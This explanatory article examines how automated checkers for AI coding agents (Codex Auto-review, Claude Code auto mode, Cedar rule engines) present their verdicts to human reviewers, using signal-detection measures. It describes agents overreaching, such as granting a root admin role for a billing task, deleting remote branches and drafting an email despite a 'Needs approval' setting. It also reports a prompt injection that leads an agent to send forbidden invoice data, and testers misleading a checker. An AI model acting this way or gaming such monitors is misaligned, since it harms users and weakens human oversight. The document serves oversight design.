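# Explaining automated safety decisions about AI agents to human reviewers

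## What a human reviewer is shown when an AI agent's action is checked

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands on a computer, editing files, or calling online services like an email account or a cloud provider. Its mistakes can do more than give a user wrong text, as a chatbot's do. For example, it can delete a folder or post a confidential file on a public website. Developers therefore usually add a check after an agent proposes an action and before the action runs.

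The simplest check is a permission prompt. The agent pauses, the screen shows the proposed action, and a human reviewer allows or denies it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) looked at 21 agent products as they stood in April 2026 and found approval steps of this kind in 15.

Another check is automated. Software that many developers call a guardrail examines a proposed action and decides whether to allow it, block it, or ask a person. Some guardrails only match text patterns, such as a command known to erase a disk. Others are AI models that read the user's request along with the action. Both kinds apply a policy, a set of rules about what the agent may do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such policy, for the company's coding agent Claude Code. The policy has rules that block actions, such as sending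 internal data to outside services; exceptions to those rules, such as installing software packages that the project already lists; and guidance on what counts as the user's consent.

The hard cases involve consent. In one incident, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a codebase), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server. The policy blocks this action because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. An action that goes beyond what the user's task called for is an overreach. An agent can overreach by taking too much initiative, without any attacker or malice.

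A reviewer may see a checker's verdict at several points. The checker may pass the decision to a person, or it may block the action, after which the agent asks the user for approval. An administrator may also read a log of verdicts days later. Current prompts often give reviewers very little to judge by. The least informative ones that Wang and colleagues found show only "Allow this action?" with no context. The next level shows the raw text of the command, which a programmer can often judge but most other people can't. Some products add a note on why the action is risky. Others show a before-and-after comparison of the changed files, a plan of the whole task, or a summary that the reviewer can expand. But the comparisons and plans mostly accompany file edits and whole-task approvals, and the ordinary prompt is still one line of command text.

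A reviewer who sees only a one-line command may not be able to tell what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) counts uninformative prompts as a factor in 31 of the 290 reports it analyses. One example is the command `python3 setup.py`, which looks like a routine installation step, but a person who approves it authorises whatever code the script contains.

### One blocked action, explained five ways

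Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) briefly describes a case inside the company in which an agent was asked to set up read-only billing access, which lets someone view invoices and spending but not change anything. The agent chose a cloud role (a named set of permissions) that grants full administrative control at the root of the account. Anthropic's automated checker detected that the role would have granted more access than was requested and stopped the action.

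The role the agent chose would have worked in the sense that whoever got it could have read every invoice, but they could also have done almost anything else in the account. A hurried reviewer would not have known that from the words "grant billing access".

Here are five things a reviewer could receive about this action. The wording, the rule number and the individual permissions are invented. Only the mismatch comes from Anthropic.

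| Form | Sample wording (invented) |
|---|---|
| Bare verdict | Blocked. |
| Rationale | The task calls for reading billing data. This role would also allow changes to everything else in the account. |
| Matched rule | Rule 14: Do not grant a role broader than the task requires. |
| Check results | Secrets in command: pass. Known cloud account: pass. Role within requested scope: fail. |
| Evidence | Requested: view invoices, view spending. Role grants: view invoices, view spending, create users, change passwords, delete databases, close account. |

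A reviewer who sees only the verdict must either trust the checker or start from scratch. The rationale, a sentence or two that the checker writes to justify its verdict, is the easiest to read, but it could be entirely wrong. The matched rule, which is the policy rule that determined the verdict, shows which standard the checker applied but not whether the action breaches it. Check results identify the one test that failed, but a reviewer who doesn't know how the scope test works still has to trust its result. With the two permission lists, the reviewer can see the problem without the checker's help, provided the lists are correct, which depends on where they came from.

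The billing case is easy to show a reviewer because everything that matters fits on one screen. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case. An agent is matching up a company's supplier invoices, and the user has told it that the outside auditor may receive only summary totals. The agent reads a vendor's note containing hidden instructions and follows them, copying the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to email that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved, the tool is permitted and the file name looks ordinary, but the email would give the auditor the raw invoice data that the user prohibited sending.

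Details about the final step alone, however many, would not reveal the combined effect of the agent's actions. Hossain and colleagues conclude that an approval screen should quote the user's original restriction word for word, show the exact action as a trusted recorder logged it rather than as the agent described it, and state the combined effect of this step and the earlier ones. It should also link each claim to the logged events behind it. In the invoice case, the combined effect can be stated in one sentence: the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and this step would send it to the auditor.

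### Four meanings of "explainable"

People who call a checker's decisions explainable may mean any of four properties, and an explanation can have one without the others.

People who ask for an explanation may want one that the reviewer understands. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards institute NIST, calls such an explanation "meaningful" and stresses that this depends on the audience. For example, "full administrative control at the account root" is clear to a cloud engineer but may mean nothing to an accountant who wanted to see the bills.

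They may mean that the explanation reflects how the checker reached its verdict. Phillips and colleagues call this explanation accuracy and distinguish it from decision accuracy, which is whether the verdict was right. Suppose a checker blocked the billing action only because the word "root" appeared in the command, and a language model then wrote the rationale in the table. The block is correct and the rationale describes the role accurately, but it gives the wrong reason for the verdict. A reviewer who believes it will expect the checker to stop the next over-broad role too, whether or not "root" appears in its name.

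A third meaning is that the reviewer can check the explanation against facts. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help people make decisions only so far as they let a person verify the AI's answer. In the paper's example, an AI says there is a way through a maze, and the person can either believe it or solve the maze. If the AI also highlights a path, the person can check the answer in seconds by tracing it. The permission lists in the billing example work the same way.

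Fok and Weld go further and call faithfulness to the AI's reasoning largely irrelevant here. That seems right for one decision about one role, since a reviewer who can see "delete databases" in the list doesn't need to know how the checker reached its decision. The claim is much less convincing for someone deciding whether to keep using the checker next month, and Fok and Weld acknowledge that faithful explanations may help with debugging an AI or predicting how it will generalise. Verification can also reveal a mistake without settling the whole question. If a highlighted path through a maze crosses a wall, the path is wrong, but the maze may still have another exit. Similarly, one excess permission proves that the role is too broad, but a list with no obvious problems doesn't prove that the action is safe in other respects.

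In the last meaning, the explanation tells the reviewer what to do next. Reeder, Kowalczyk and Shostack, of Microsoft's usable-security team, say in *Helping Engineers Design NEAT Security Warnings* that software should show a warning only if the user could realistically take steps that lead to the right decision, both when there is an attack and when there isn't. Their checklist for a warning's content, which The Register (2012) reproduced, includes the user's choices as well as the evidence. For the billing action, a useful next step would be "assign the read-only billing role instead".

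Words alone may not be enough for that. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into monitoring and intervening. To monitor, a person must have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, the person also needs the authority and skill to act, and an action that is feasible at that moment. A reviewer may understand the billing problem and still only be able to allow or deny the action. According to Wang and colleagues, the most common design in current products offers those two options, plus a way to remember the choice. A few products let the reviewer edit the action before approving it, which here would mean swapping the role.

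### Judging the action and judging the verdict

Once a checker has blocked an agent's request for a role, the reviewer can ask whether the agent should get the role or whether the checker was right to block the request. These questions are logically equivalent, but people approach them differently. To answer the first, the reviewer looks at the role and the request, while to answer the second, they may look mostly at the checker's track record and how confident its rationale sounds. Benk and Miller (2026) draw this distinction in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* and argue that when people see an AI recommendation, their judgement of it gets mixed up with their judgement of the case.

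Overreliance means accepting an AI's judgement when it is wrong. It differs from rubber-stamping, which means approving without examining anything and can happen even when there is no automated checker. If a checker is right 95 times in 100, a reviewer who always agrees with it is also right 95 times in 100, so the review does not improve accuracy.

### Catch rate and false-alarm rate

Two numbers measure how well a reviewer or a checker separates dangerous actions from harmless ones. The catch rate is the share of dangerous actions it stops, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it rejects. (Anthropic reports a false-negative rate, which is 100% minus the catch rate, and a false-positive rate, which is the false-alarm rate.) When a reviewer judges verdicts, the catch rate is the share of wrong verdicts the reviewer overturns, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct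 verdicts the reviewer overturns.

The approval rate is the easiest number for products to collect, but it is neither of these. Anthropic puts it at 97% for permission prompts in Claude Code. A hypothetical example has three reviewers and 1,000 prompts, 10 of them dangerous.

| Reviewer | Dangerous actions caught | Harmless actions rejected | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
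| A | 10 of 10 | 20 of 990 | 100% | 2.0% | 97% |
| B | 0 of 10 | 30 of 990 | 0% | 3.0% | 97% |
| C | 0 of 10 | 0 of 990 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A and B have the same approval rate because each rejects 30 prompts, but A stops every unsafe action and B stops none. A high approval rate isn't necessarily a bad sign, since a flawless reviewer would approve 99% of prompts. Overall accuracy is no better as a guide. A makes the right call on 98% of prompts, while C, who approves everything unread, is right on 99%. The catch rate can also mislead on its own, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every unsafe action. Hossain and colleagues make this point about their own study, and report approvals of legitimate actions alongside approvals of unsafe ones.

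### Telling better, or accepting more

Even with both rates in hand, it takes some care to say whether an explanation has helped. Reviewers may have become better at telling dangerous actions from harmless ones, or they may simply have become readier to say yes. Signal detection theory, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied to the oversight of AI, separates the two. Write $H$ for the catch rate and $F$ for the false-alarm rate, and let $Z$ convert a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, 2.3% becomes about −2). Then

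$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H) + Z(F)].$$

Sensitivity measures how well the reviewer distinguishes dangerous actions from safe ones. The criterion measures how much evidence of danger the reviewer demands before rejecting an action.

On the same 1,000 prompts, a suspicious reviewer catches about 8 of the 10 dangerous actions but also rejects 157 harmless ones ($H$ = 84%, $F$ = 16%, $d'$ = 2). Adding an explanation to every prompt could lead to either of two outcomes. In the first, harmless rejections drop to 23 and catches drop to 5. Work goes faster and people complain less, but three more dangerous actions get through, and $d'$ is still 2 because the reviewer has only become more willing to approve actions. In the second, harmless rejections drop to 23 but catches stay at 8, which raises $d'$ to 3 because the reviewer has learned something from the explanations. The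 approval rate is about 97% in both outcomes.

Benk and Miller asked 290 people to look at sets of 16 words and judge whether a given theme was present. Some had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but all three groups that saw an AI recommendation needed less evidence to declare a theme present than people working without AI. The estimated shift in this threshold was largest, at 0.34 on the criterion scale, when the recommendation came with an explanation, compared with 0.19 for a recommendation alone. A group that could explore the evidence with AI help but got no recommendation showed no significant shift. Knowing more about the task made people better at telling real themes from false ones but did not reduce the shift in their threshold. The task was to spot themes in word puzzles, so the result applies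 to approving an agent's commands only by analogy.

Reviewers can be right to shift towards the AI's judgement. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) gives the standard result that a person working with an alarm does best by using a lower threshold when the alarm has sounded than when it hasn't. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models how people take AI advice and finds that a general readiness to accept it improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can worsen them when the person is more accurate. A persuasive rationale from a good checker could therefore lead to more correct decisions without making reviewers any better at spotting the checker's mistakes. For example, the billing role would stay blocked, but the next over-broad role would go through if the checker wrongly allowed it with an equally fluent rationale.

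## Verdicts and rationales from AI reviewers in coding agents

During 2026, OpenAI added Auto-review to its coding agent, Codex, and Anthropic added auto mode to its own, Claude Code. Each feature is an automated checker that uses a language model to answer permission prompts in the user's place. The manuals for both give the exact words on the screen, so they are good evidence of what a rationale contains and who can read it. They can't show whether the rationale is accurate or whether anybody reads it.

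### Codex Auto-review

Codex runs its commands in a sandbox, where the operating system limits what they can access. In the usual setup, the agent can edit the current project and run programs there, but it can't reach the internet. Anything beyond that needs approval. OpenAI stresses in *Auto-review*, the manual page for the feature as of May 2026, that turning it on changes only who answers the approval requests, not the sandbox limits.

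The checker therefore gets the requests that would otherwise wait for a person. These include requests to run commands outside the sandbox, make blocked network connections, edit files outside the permitted folders, visit a new website, and call outside services that require approval. The checker never reviews what the agent does inside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of use within OpenAI, in which the checker received 720 of 10,000 actions and denied seven.

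The checker receives the exact action and a shortened transcript with each request. The transcript typically includes the user's messages, the updates the agent showed the user, and the relevant tool calls with their outputs (a tool call is one use of a command, file operation or online service). It leaves out the agent's hidden reasoning. The checker can also run read-only commands to look things up, though OpenAI says it rarely does.

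It then applies a written policy, which OpenAI publishes with Codex's source code, so someone puzzled by a denial can look up the standard behind it. The policy targets four kinds of harm: sending private data or secrets to untrusted destinations, hunting for credentials, weakening security in a broad or lasting way, and destroying things that are hard to restore. A company can replace the part of the policy that concerns its own systems. Users can also write their own version, but the company's takes precedence.

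The verdict depends on how risky the action is and how far the user authorised it. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead when the policy allows them, and the policy denies critical-risk actions. A high-risk action can go ahead only if the user has given enough authorisation and no rule forbids it. In the billing case, such a checker would presumably rate full administrative control as high risk and the user's authorisation for it as low, since the user had asked only for read access. A person could understand most of what had gone wrong from those two ratings alone.

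The AI reviewer can return a rationale with its verdict. Daniel Vaughan's *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* (2026), an article on an independent site about Codex, lists four fields in the record of each review: the status, the risk level, the user's authorisation and a free-text rationale. Only the status is required, so a valid record may contain no explanation.

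If the checker denies the action, Codex passes the rationale to the agent and tells it not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround. The agent must either take a materially safer route or stop and ask the user. Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews in that turn. The action also doesn't run if the checker fails, returns something Codex can't parse, or times out. After a timeout, Codex tells the agent that the timeout doesn't prove the action is dangerous.

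A user who disagrees with a denial can type `/approve`, which opens a list of up to ten recent denials, and approve one action for one retry. The approval covers only that exact action. The retry goes back through the checker, which now has the user's approval in its context but can still deny the action if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. While Auto-review is on, the policy's author therefore has final say over some actions.

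Users have to switch Auto-review on. According to Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026), this used to take three matching settings, and a user who missed one got the ordinary prompts instead. A release in August added a single option, `--approve-for-me`, which turns Auto-review on for one session. According to Anthropic, OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review about a week earlier, so the limits documented in May may have changed.

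### Claude Code auto mode

Auto mode began as an optional research preview, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented as a middle path between approving every command and skipping all checks. By November 2026 it was the built-in default on every plan for new sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. A Claude Code user may therefore have an automated checker without having chosen one, although Claude Code shows a notice the first time.

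Claude Code first checks whether a permission rule, written by the user or their organisation, allows the action, forbids it or requires a prompt. If no rule applies, Claude Code allows read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder, except for certain protected files and the first read outside that folder. Nearly everything else goes to the checker, which Anthropic calls the classifier. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to permit any code, such as one that allows every Python command, because they would let dangerous commands bypass the checker.

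Anthropic's engineers originally described a checker with two stages. The first stage decides whether to block an action by outputting a single word, yes or no, without reasoning. Its instructions are to err towards blocking. If the answer is no, the action runs. If it is yes, a second stage reads the same material and reasons step by step before giving the final verdict.

Anthropic tried this on 10,000 real tool calls by its own staff and on 52 real overreaches. The first stage alone had a false-alarm rate of 8.5% and a catch rate of 93.4%. Adding the second stage lowered the false-alarm rate to 0.4% and the catch rate to 83%. In signal detection terms, the second stage's reasoning made the checker better at telling dangerous actions from harmless ones ($d'$ rose from about 2.9 to 3.6) and much readier to approve actions ($c$ rose from about −0.07 to 0.85). The exact values are unreliable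 because the sample had only 52 dangerous actions.

Anthropic changed what users see after a block more than once during the year. According to the September version of Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, most sessions showed only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier" as the reason, because the checker scored each action on an internal severity scale and didn't write an explanation. A minority of sessions used a model that wrote a short explanation, which Anthropic advised users to treat as a hint about which destination or intention the checker had been missing.

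By October, the checker usually gave the name of the matched rule as its reason, such as "Data Exfiltration", and a user could print the rule's full wording with a separate command. This is more useful than the fixed text, and a two-word label is too short to contain a fluent but wrong argument. But as with any matched rule, the reader still has to work out whether the action really breaks it. The label also comes from a language model, so it could be the wrong one.

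Anthropic explains that a person can find a blocked action in three places. Claude Code shows a short notice with the reason, the conversation shows the tool call with the reason beneath it, and a tab in the permissions menu lists recent denials. In September, that tab identified a shell command only by the agent's description of it, so anyone who reviewed a denial there relied on the agent's account of its own action. The October version also shows the command. Claude Code doesn't list a blocked action in the tab if the checker failed to produce a verdict.

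From the list, the user can mark an action for retry, and Claude Code then tells the agent that it may try again. The user can also give permission in the conversation, but Anthropic requires the message to name the specific thing that makes the action dangerous. "You can force-push" is not enough, because it doesn't name the branch whose history the command would overwrite. Even a specific message normally covers only one action. No message can clear certain blocks, including those on sending code or secrets to outside parties. A user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

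After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the ordinary permission prompts return. Approving the prompted action resumes auto mode. When Claude Code runs unattended, such as in an overnight job, nobody is there to answer a prompt. Anthropic's engineers originally had it end such a run when it reached either limit, but by November the agent carried on without the blocked action.

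### What each checker reads

A checker's reasons can draw only on material that the checker received, and here the two designs differ sharply.

| Material | Codex Auto-review | Claude Code auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's messages to the user | Yes | No |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |
| Agent's tool calls | Relevant ones | All except read-only lookups |
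| Results of tool calls | Relevant ones | No, apart from a few additions |

Anthropic's engineers removed the agent's messages from the checker's input so that the agent couldn't persuade it to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved something. They removed tool results because attackers hide instructions in web pages and files. In tests, adding the agent's messages and tool results made the checker worse at catching overreaches. Removing the user's messages along with the other two gave the highest catch rate, but the checker then blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

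The drawback is that the checker often can't determine where a detail came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the checker can't determine whether the agent found it in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Codex's checker can read the list and refer to it in the rationale. But it also reads the agent's own account of what it is doing, and a rationale could repeat that account to the user as if it were an independent finding. Trębacz and colleagues don't report how often this happens, but they say OpenAI's internal testers found ways to mislead the checker into approving commands.

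Anthropic has since given the checker back some facts that a human reviewer would also want to see. Before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, Claude Code itself looks for unsaved work and tells the checker whether there is any. After the safety company Apollo Research tested auto mode with synthetic attacks, Anthropic responded mainly by adding more context of this kind, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

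Anthropic's list of what auto mode's checker reads describes checks that Claude Code requests itself. In many sessions, however, Anthropic's servers now carry out the check as part of running the agent, and the documentation's section on those server checks doesn't specify what they read.

Auto mode's checker can also miss instructions the user gave earlier. If a user says "don't push", the checker treats that as a reason to block any command that uploads the code. But it finds the instruction by rereading the conversation each time, and Claude Code condenses long conversations to save space. If the condensed version omits the instruction, the checker may approve the upload, and the user would see no explanation on the screen. Anthropic recommends a permission rule for any restriction that must always apply.

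### Who receives the reason

In both products, the agent immediately receives the reason for a denial, mainly so that it can keep working. Trębacz and colleagues say that a rejection should give Codex enough information to continue safely without asking the user for approval or guidance. Inside OpenAI, Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of the denials it received. Anthropic's engineers likewise argue that a mistaken block, which might otherwise have halted a long task, usually requires only one retry.

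Claude Code follows the same pattern when an agent hands part of its task to a helper agent. The checker examines the helper's work at the end, and if it finds a problem, Claude Code attaches a security warning to the helper's report. The agent that asked for the work reads that warning.

An agent and a person need different things from a rationale. An agent that reads "this role is broader than the task requires" can try a narrower role. A person deciding whether to override the block needs to know what the role permits and whether the checker got that right. A precise rationale can also show the agent how to disguise its next attempt. Both companies tell the agent not to work around a block and stop it after repeated denials, and OpenAI also monitors for attempts to game the checker.

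So people mostly see these reasons late, when the agent has run out of safer options or when someone goes looking for them. Administrators have somewhat better access. Codex can export a log that includes each approval decision, though this is off by default. OpenAI says each decision's entry records whether the answer was yes or no and whether it came from the configuration or the user. An administrator can use these entries to count decisions, but they don't contain enough information to judge them. Claude Code lets an administrator attach a small program, called a hook, that runs at every denial and receives the exact command.

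OpenAI (2026) explains how its security team uses such logs. When monitoring software reports that Codex did something unusual on an employee's computer, a separate AI agent reviews the original request, the tool calls and their results, and the approval decisions. Its analysis helps the team tell an honest mistake from something that needs escalation. The staff make the judgement themselves, starting from one AI system's account of what another allowed.

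### What a reviewer can learn about an approved action

A reviewer who wants to catch the checker's wrong approvals needs information about the actions it let through, because a wrong approval looks like any other. Wrong denials are easier to notice, since the agent stops or reports that it was blocked.

The Codex app shows each review with a status such as "Approved" or "Denied", and OpenAI says the entry can include the risk level and the authorisation level. A reviewer could use these to look only at approvals marked as high risk. To find the reasons for those approvals, the reviewer would probably have to open the transcripts of the checker's sessions, which Codex keeps on the user's computer. OpenAI suggests asking Codex to analyse these transcripts before changing the policy. This is practical, but it relies on the agent to explain how it was supervised.

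Claude Code provides less information about approvals. The conversation shows that a command ran, but the documentation describes a list of recent denials and a hook for denials, with no equivalent for approvals. The two-stage design also usually produces no rationale for an approval. Anthropic's figures imply that, out of 1,000 harmless actions, 915 pass on the first stage's single-word verdict, 81 pass after the second stage reasons about them, and the checker blocks 4.

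For most of the dangerous actions that got through, the checker did produce an argument for the wrong answer. The first stage missed 6.6% of the overreaches and the full system missed 17%, so in roughly three-fifths of the misses the first stage had flagged the action and the second stage had reasoned its way to approving it. Anthropic's engineers read such misses and found that in most of them the checker had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For instance, a user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, which is a proposed change to shared code), and the checker accepted this as permission to overwrite the branch's history.

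A person could catch that kind of mistake in seconds by seeing only the command and the user's sentence that the checker took as permission for it. Neither company documents a display like this for approved actions. According to the September documentation, in most sessions Claude Code's checker scores actions without writing an explanation, so the information needed for such a display may no longer exist in readable form.

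### A comparison of 21 proposals and five products

Both manuals come from the companies that sell the products. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 designs, nearly all from research papers, that let individual users set an agent's permissions. They also tested five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork (Anthropic's agent for desktop files), ChatGPT in chat mode, ChatGPT in agent mode, and Codex. For each agent, they granted a few permissions to a new account, set tasks that needed them, repeated this under every available setting, and then revoked the permissions to check whether revocation worked.

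The 21 research designs had three recurring aims. Twelve tried to save the user effort, for example by accepting rules in plain English or by predicting them from the task. Eleven stated their policies in a formal language. Twelve enforced their policies deterministically, meaning that either ordinary code gives the same verdict on the same input every time or the user decides. None fully achieved all three aims. Only six designs clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, which most of the commercial agents allowed.

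The commercial agents tended either to ask the user about one action after another or to leave the decision to an AI model that users could barely inspect or control. Codex did comparatively well because Auto-review is an explicit setting that a user can turn off at any time. However, the setting applies to every tool in a session, so a user can't have Auto-review handle requests about network access and still be asked about email. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for explicit approval of every action that a permission covered. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail in that browser without asking.

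The Claude chatbot had three settings for each tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". In the most striking result, Claude created an email draft without asking, even though "Needs approval" was selected. Michael and Roesner found this out from the browser's technical log, where the request was tagged as requiring no approval. The interface did not show that an automated decision had been made. The only explanation came from Claude, which said when asked afterwards that it had inferred permission from their prompt. The researchers reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic.

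A user who selects "Needs approval" reasonably concludes that no prompt means no action. In this case that was false, although the result was only an unsent draft. Michael and Roesner could observe these closed products only from outside. They didn't test Claude Code's auto mode, which users can switch off, and mention it only as another case of the same trade-off. In late October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, so the "Needs approval" setting may work differently now.

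## Matched rules and pass/fail results

A rule engine can judge an agent's actions without a language model. People write the rules in advance in a formal language, and ordinary software applies them to each action. Its explanations are shorter than the rationales in Codex, but it can record exactly which rule produced each verdict.

### From a request to a verdict

Cedar is an open-source policy language from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, which uses it to control agents on its AgentCore platform. A gateway sits between the agent and its tools, and the rule engine checks every tool call that passes through it. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives two rules for an agent that can issue refunds. One permits refunds under $500, and the other forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old.

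Suppose the agent tries to refund $120 on an order from 120 days ago. According to Cedar's documentation, a request has four fields: who is acting (the principal), the action, the resource it affects, and a context for any other details. Here the context would include the amount and the order date. The engine checks every rule against these fields, starting with whether the principal, action and resource fit. If they do, it evaluates the rule's conditions. The result for each rule is true, false or an error.

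Both refund rules are true, so they conflict. Cedar always denies a request if any forbid rule is true. Otherwise, it allows the request if at least one permit rule is true and denies it if none is. It therefore denies the $120 refund, and returns the verdict with the "determining policies", the rules that decided the outcome. Here the list contains only the forbid rule, because the permit rule was also true but didn't affect the verdict.

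The table applies the two rules to five requests with invented amounts and dates.

| Refund request | Permit if under $500 | Forbid if order is over 90 days old | Verdict | Determining rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $120, order 10 days old | True | False | Allow | Permit rule |
| $120, order 120 days old | True | True | Deny | Forbid rule |
| $700, order 10 days old | False | False | Deny | None |
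| $700, order 120 days old | False | True | Deny | Forbid rule |
| $120, order date missing | True | Error | Allow | Permit rule |

The determining rule may not be the only rule blocking the action. In the fourth row, a manager who learns that the order is too old might waive the age limit and then find that the refund is still blocked because it is too large. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a feature for this kind of what-if check, but only for rules on trial. The engine reports which of those rules would have changed the verdict if they had been in force.

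The last row is more worrying. Without an order date, the forbid rule produces an error, and Cedar skips rules that produce errors. Only the permit rule then applies, so the refund goes out. Cedar's designers accepted this because denying whenever a rule produces an error would let one faulty rule shut down an application that had been working with a hundred others. The engine reports the error, and an application can be set up to deny the request on that basis. But a reviewer who sees only the determining rule would learn that the amount was under $500 and nothing about the age check. AgentCore validates rules against the tools' declared inputs beforehand, which should make such errors rare.

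If the agent supplied the wrong order date, the engine would still apply the refund rule correctly to that date, raise no error, and return an accurate record of what it did. The order date is a tool input. AWS points out that tool inputs come from the model's own call, while some other fields, such as a customer's loyalty tier, come from a login token that the model can't alter. A reviewer therefore needs to see the rule, the values the engine used, and where each value came from.

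### When no rule matched

In the third row of the table, neither rule is true. The engine denies the refund because no rule permits it, and the list of determining rules is empty. Cedar's documentation calls this an implicit deny, as opposed to an explicit deny by a forbid rule.

In *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy*, Kanno (2025) set a refund limit of $1,000 on a test gateway and requested $2,000. The recorded reason was "Policy evaluation denied due to no determining policies", followed by an empty list. This is accurate but not very helpful, because it doesn't tell the reader that the request exceeded a $1,000 limit. To include that information, a display would have to show the permit rule that came closest to matching and the condition that failed. The engine evaluates that condition when making its decision, but Cedar's standard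 response doesn't include it.

Kanno's $2,000 refund also went through, because the gateway was in a trial mode that records verdicts without enforcing them. The trace contained "DENY", but the tool reported a successful refund. In the ordinary application logs, the refund that broke the policy looked just like a permitted one of $500. The product was then in preview and AWS may have changed its logs since, but the trial mode remains. An auditor who counts denials needs to check the mode before concluding that anything was stopped.

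With other engines, policy authors have to specify more of this themselves. In Open Policy Agent, a widely used open-source rule engine, a decision that no rule covers is undefined unless the author has set a default. The engine also has no built-in priority of forbid over permit. Styra's *complete rules must not produce multiple outputs* explains that the engine reports an error if rules give a single-valued decision two different values, so authors have to write the order of precedence. A natural way to write the refund policy is one rule that allows a refund if the amount is under $500 and the order is recent, with a default of false. An old order and an excessive amount would then both produce only "false".

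Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* lists what the engine can record about each decision. An entry includes an identifier, the time, the input, the result and the policy version, so an investigator can run the same input through the same rules again. If rules consult outside services, the entry can also store their answers, though the engine discards these if the entry gets too big. Rules appear in the entry only if their authors gave them identifiers or labels. The entry lists all the labelled rules that evaluated successfully, including any that didn't affect the outcome.

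Logs can also have gaps. Administrators can remove sensitive fields, in which case the entry lists the removed fields, or they can drop entire decisions. One example in the manual drops the decision for every request of a certain type that the engine allowed. This saves space, but a reviewer looking for wrong approvals of that type would have no entries to check.

### When a language model names the rule

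The checker in Claude Code also gives a matched rule, such as "Data Exfiltration", which could look just like a determining policy from Cedar on a screen but is produced differently. Cedar's list of determining policies is a by-product of computing its verdict. An AI checker reads the policy as text and generates both a verdict and the name of a rule. The name is a generated explanation of why the action was blocked, and it may well be correct, but nothing in the software guarantees that.

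Once an administrator deletes a Cedar rule, the engine can no longer apply or cite it. But if the administrator deletes the rule about data exfiltration from an AI checker's instructions, the model may still block uploads of secrets because it learned in training that they are dangerous. It may then cite whichever remaining rule sounds closest. Software can easily confirm that a cited rule exists, but judging whether the rule covers the action takes interpretation, and only testing can establish how often a model gets that right.

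Some systems combine the two approaches. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) mentions designs in which a language model retrieves the relevant rules and carries out the checks, and others in which a model writes the rules. It classes both as probabilistic because a model's mistake can change the verdict. That is fair as far as guarantees go, but the second kind is much better for reviewers because they can read a rule that a model wrote, correct it, and then rely on the engine to apply it the same way every time.

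AWS lets an administrator describe a rule in plain English, which a model translates into Cedar and software then analyses mathematically. The analysis can detect a rule that never permits anything, such as one that requires a customer to be in the gold and platinum tiers at once, or a rule that permits everything. It would presumably not detect a limit of $5,000 where the administrator meant $500, since that rule is consistent.

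Reading a rule correctly can be hard too. In one of AWS's examples, a policy allows bulk discounts except on limited-edition products. Somebody changes the exception so that it covers only limited-edition orders of more than 200 units. The policy looks stricter because it has an extra condition, but an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, which the old version blocked. AWS's software flags the new version as more permissive. A reviewer who saw only the text of the rule could easily miss this.

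### What a list of passes leaves out

A checker can also report each test separately, as in the invented check results for the billing action. A pass means only that the test ran and didn't detect the one thing it checks for.

In the invoice case from earlier, tests of the recipient, the tool and the file name would all pass. Cedar's rules would also miss the problem, because they apply to one request at a time. AWS has since released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to what the agent did earlier. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) gives the example of a rule against contacting outsiders after the agent has touched confidential data. Such a rule would stop the email with the raw invoice rows, but also the summary that the auditor was supposed to get. Another drawback is that AWS's mathematical analysis doesn't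 work on rules of this kind.

Even a test that covers the right events can count them wrongly. InfoQ reports AWS's example of a $5,000 cap on an agent's transfers. The agent sends three $2,000 requests at the same time. If the rule adds up completed transfers, it finds none and allows all three, totaling $6,000. If it adds up requests, it denies the third. The two versions differ by one word, and the result "Transfer total within limit: pass" would look the same under either.

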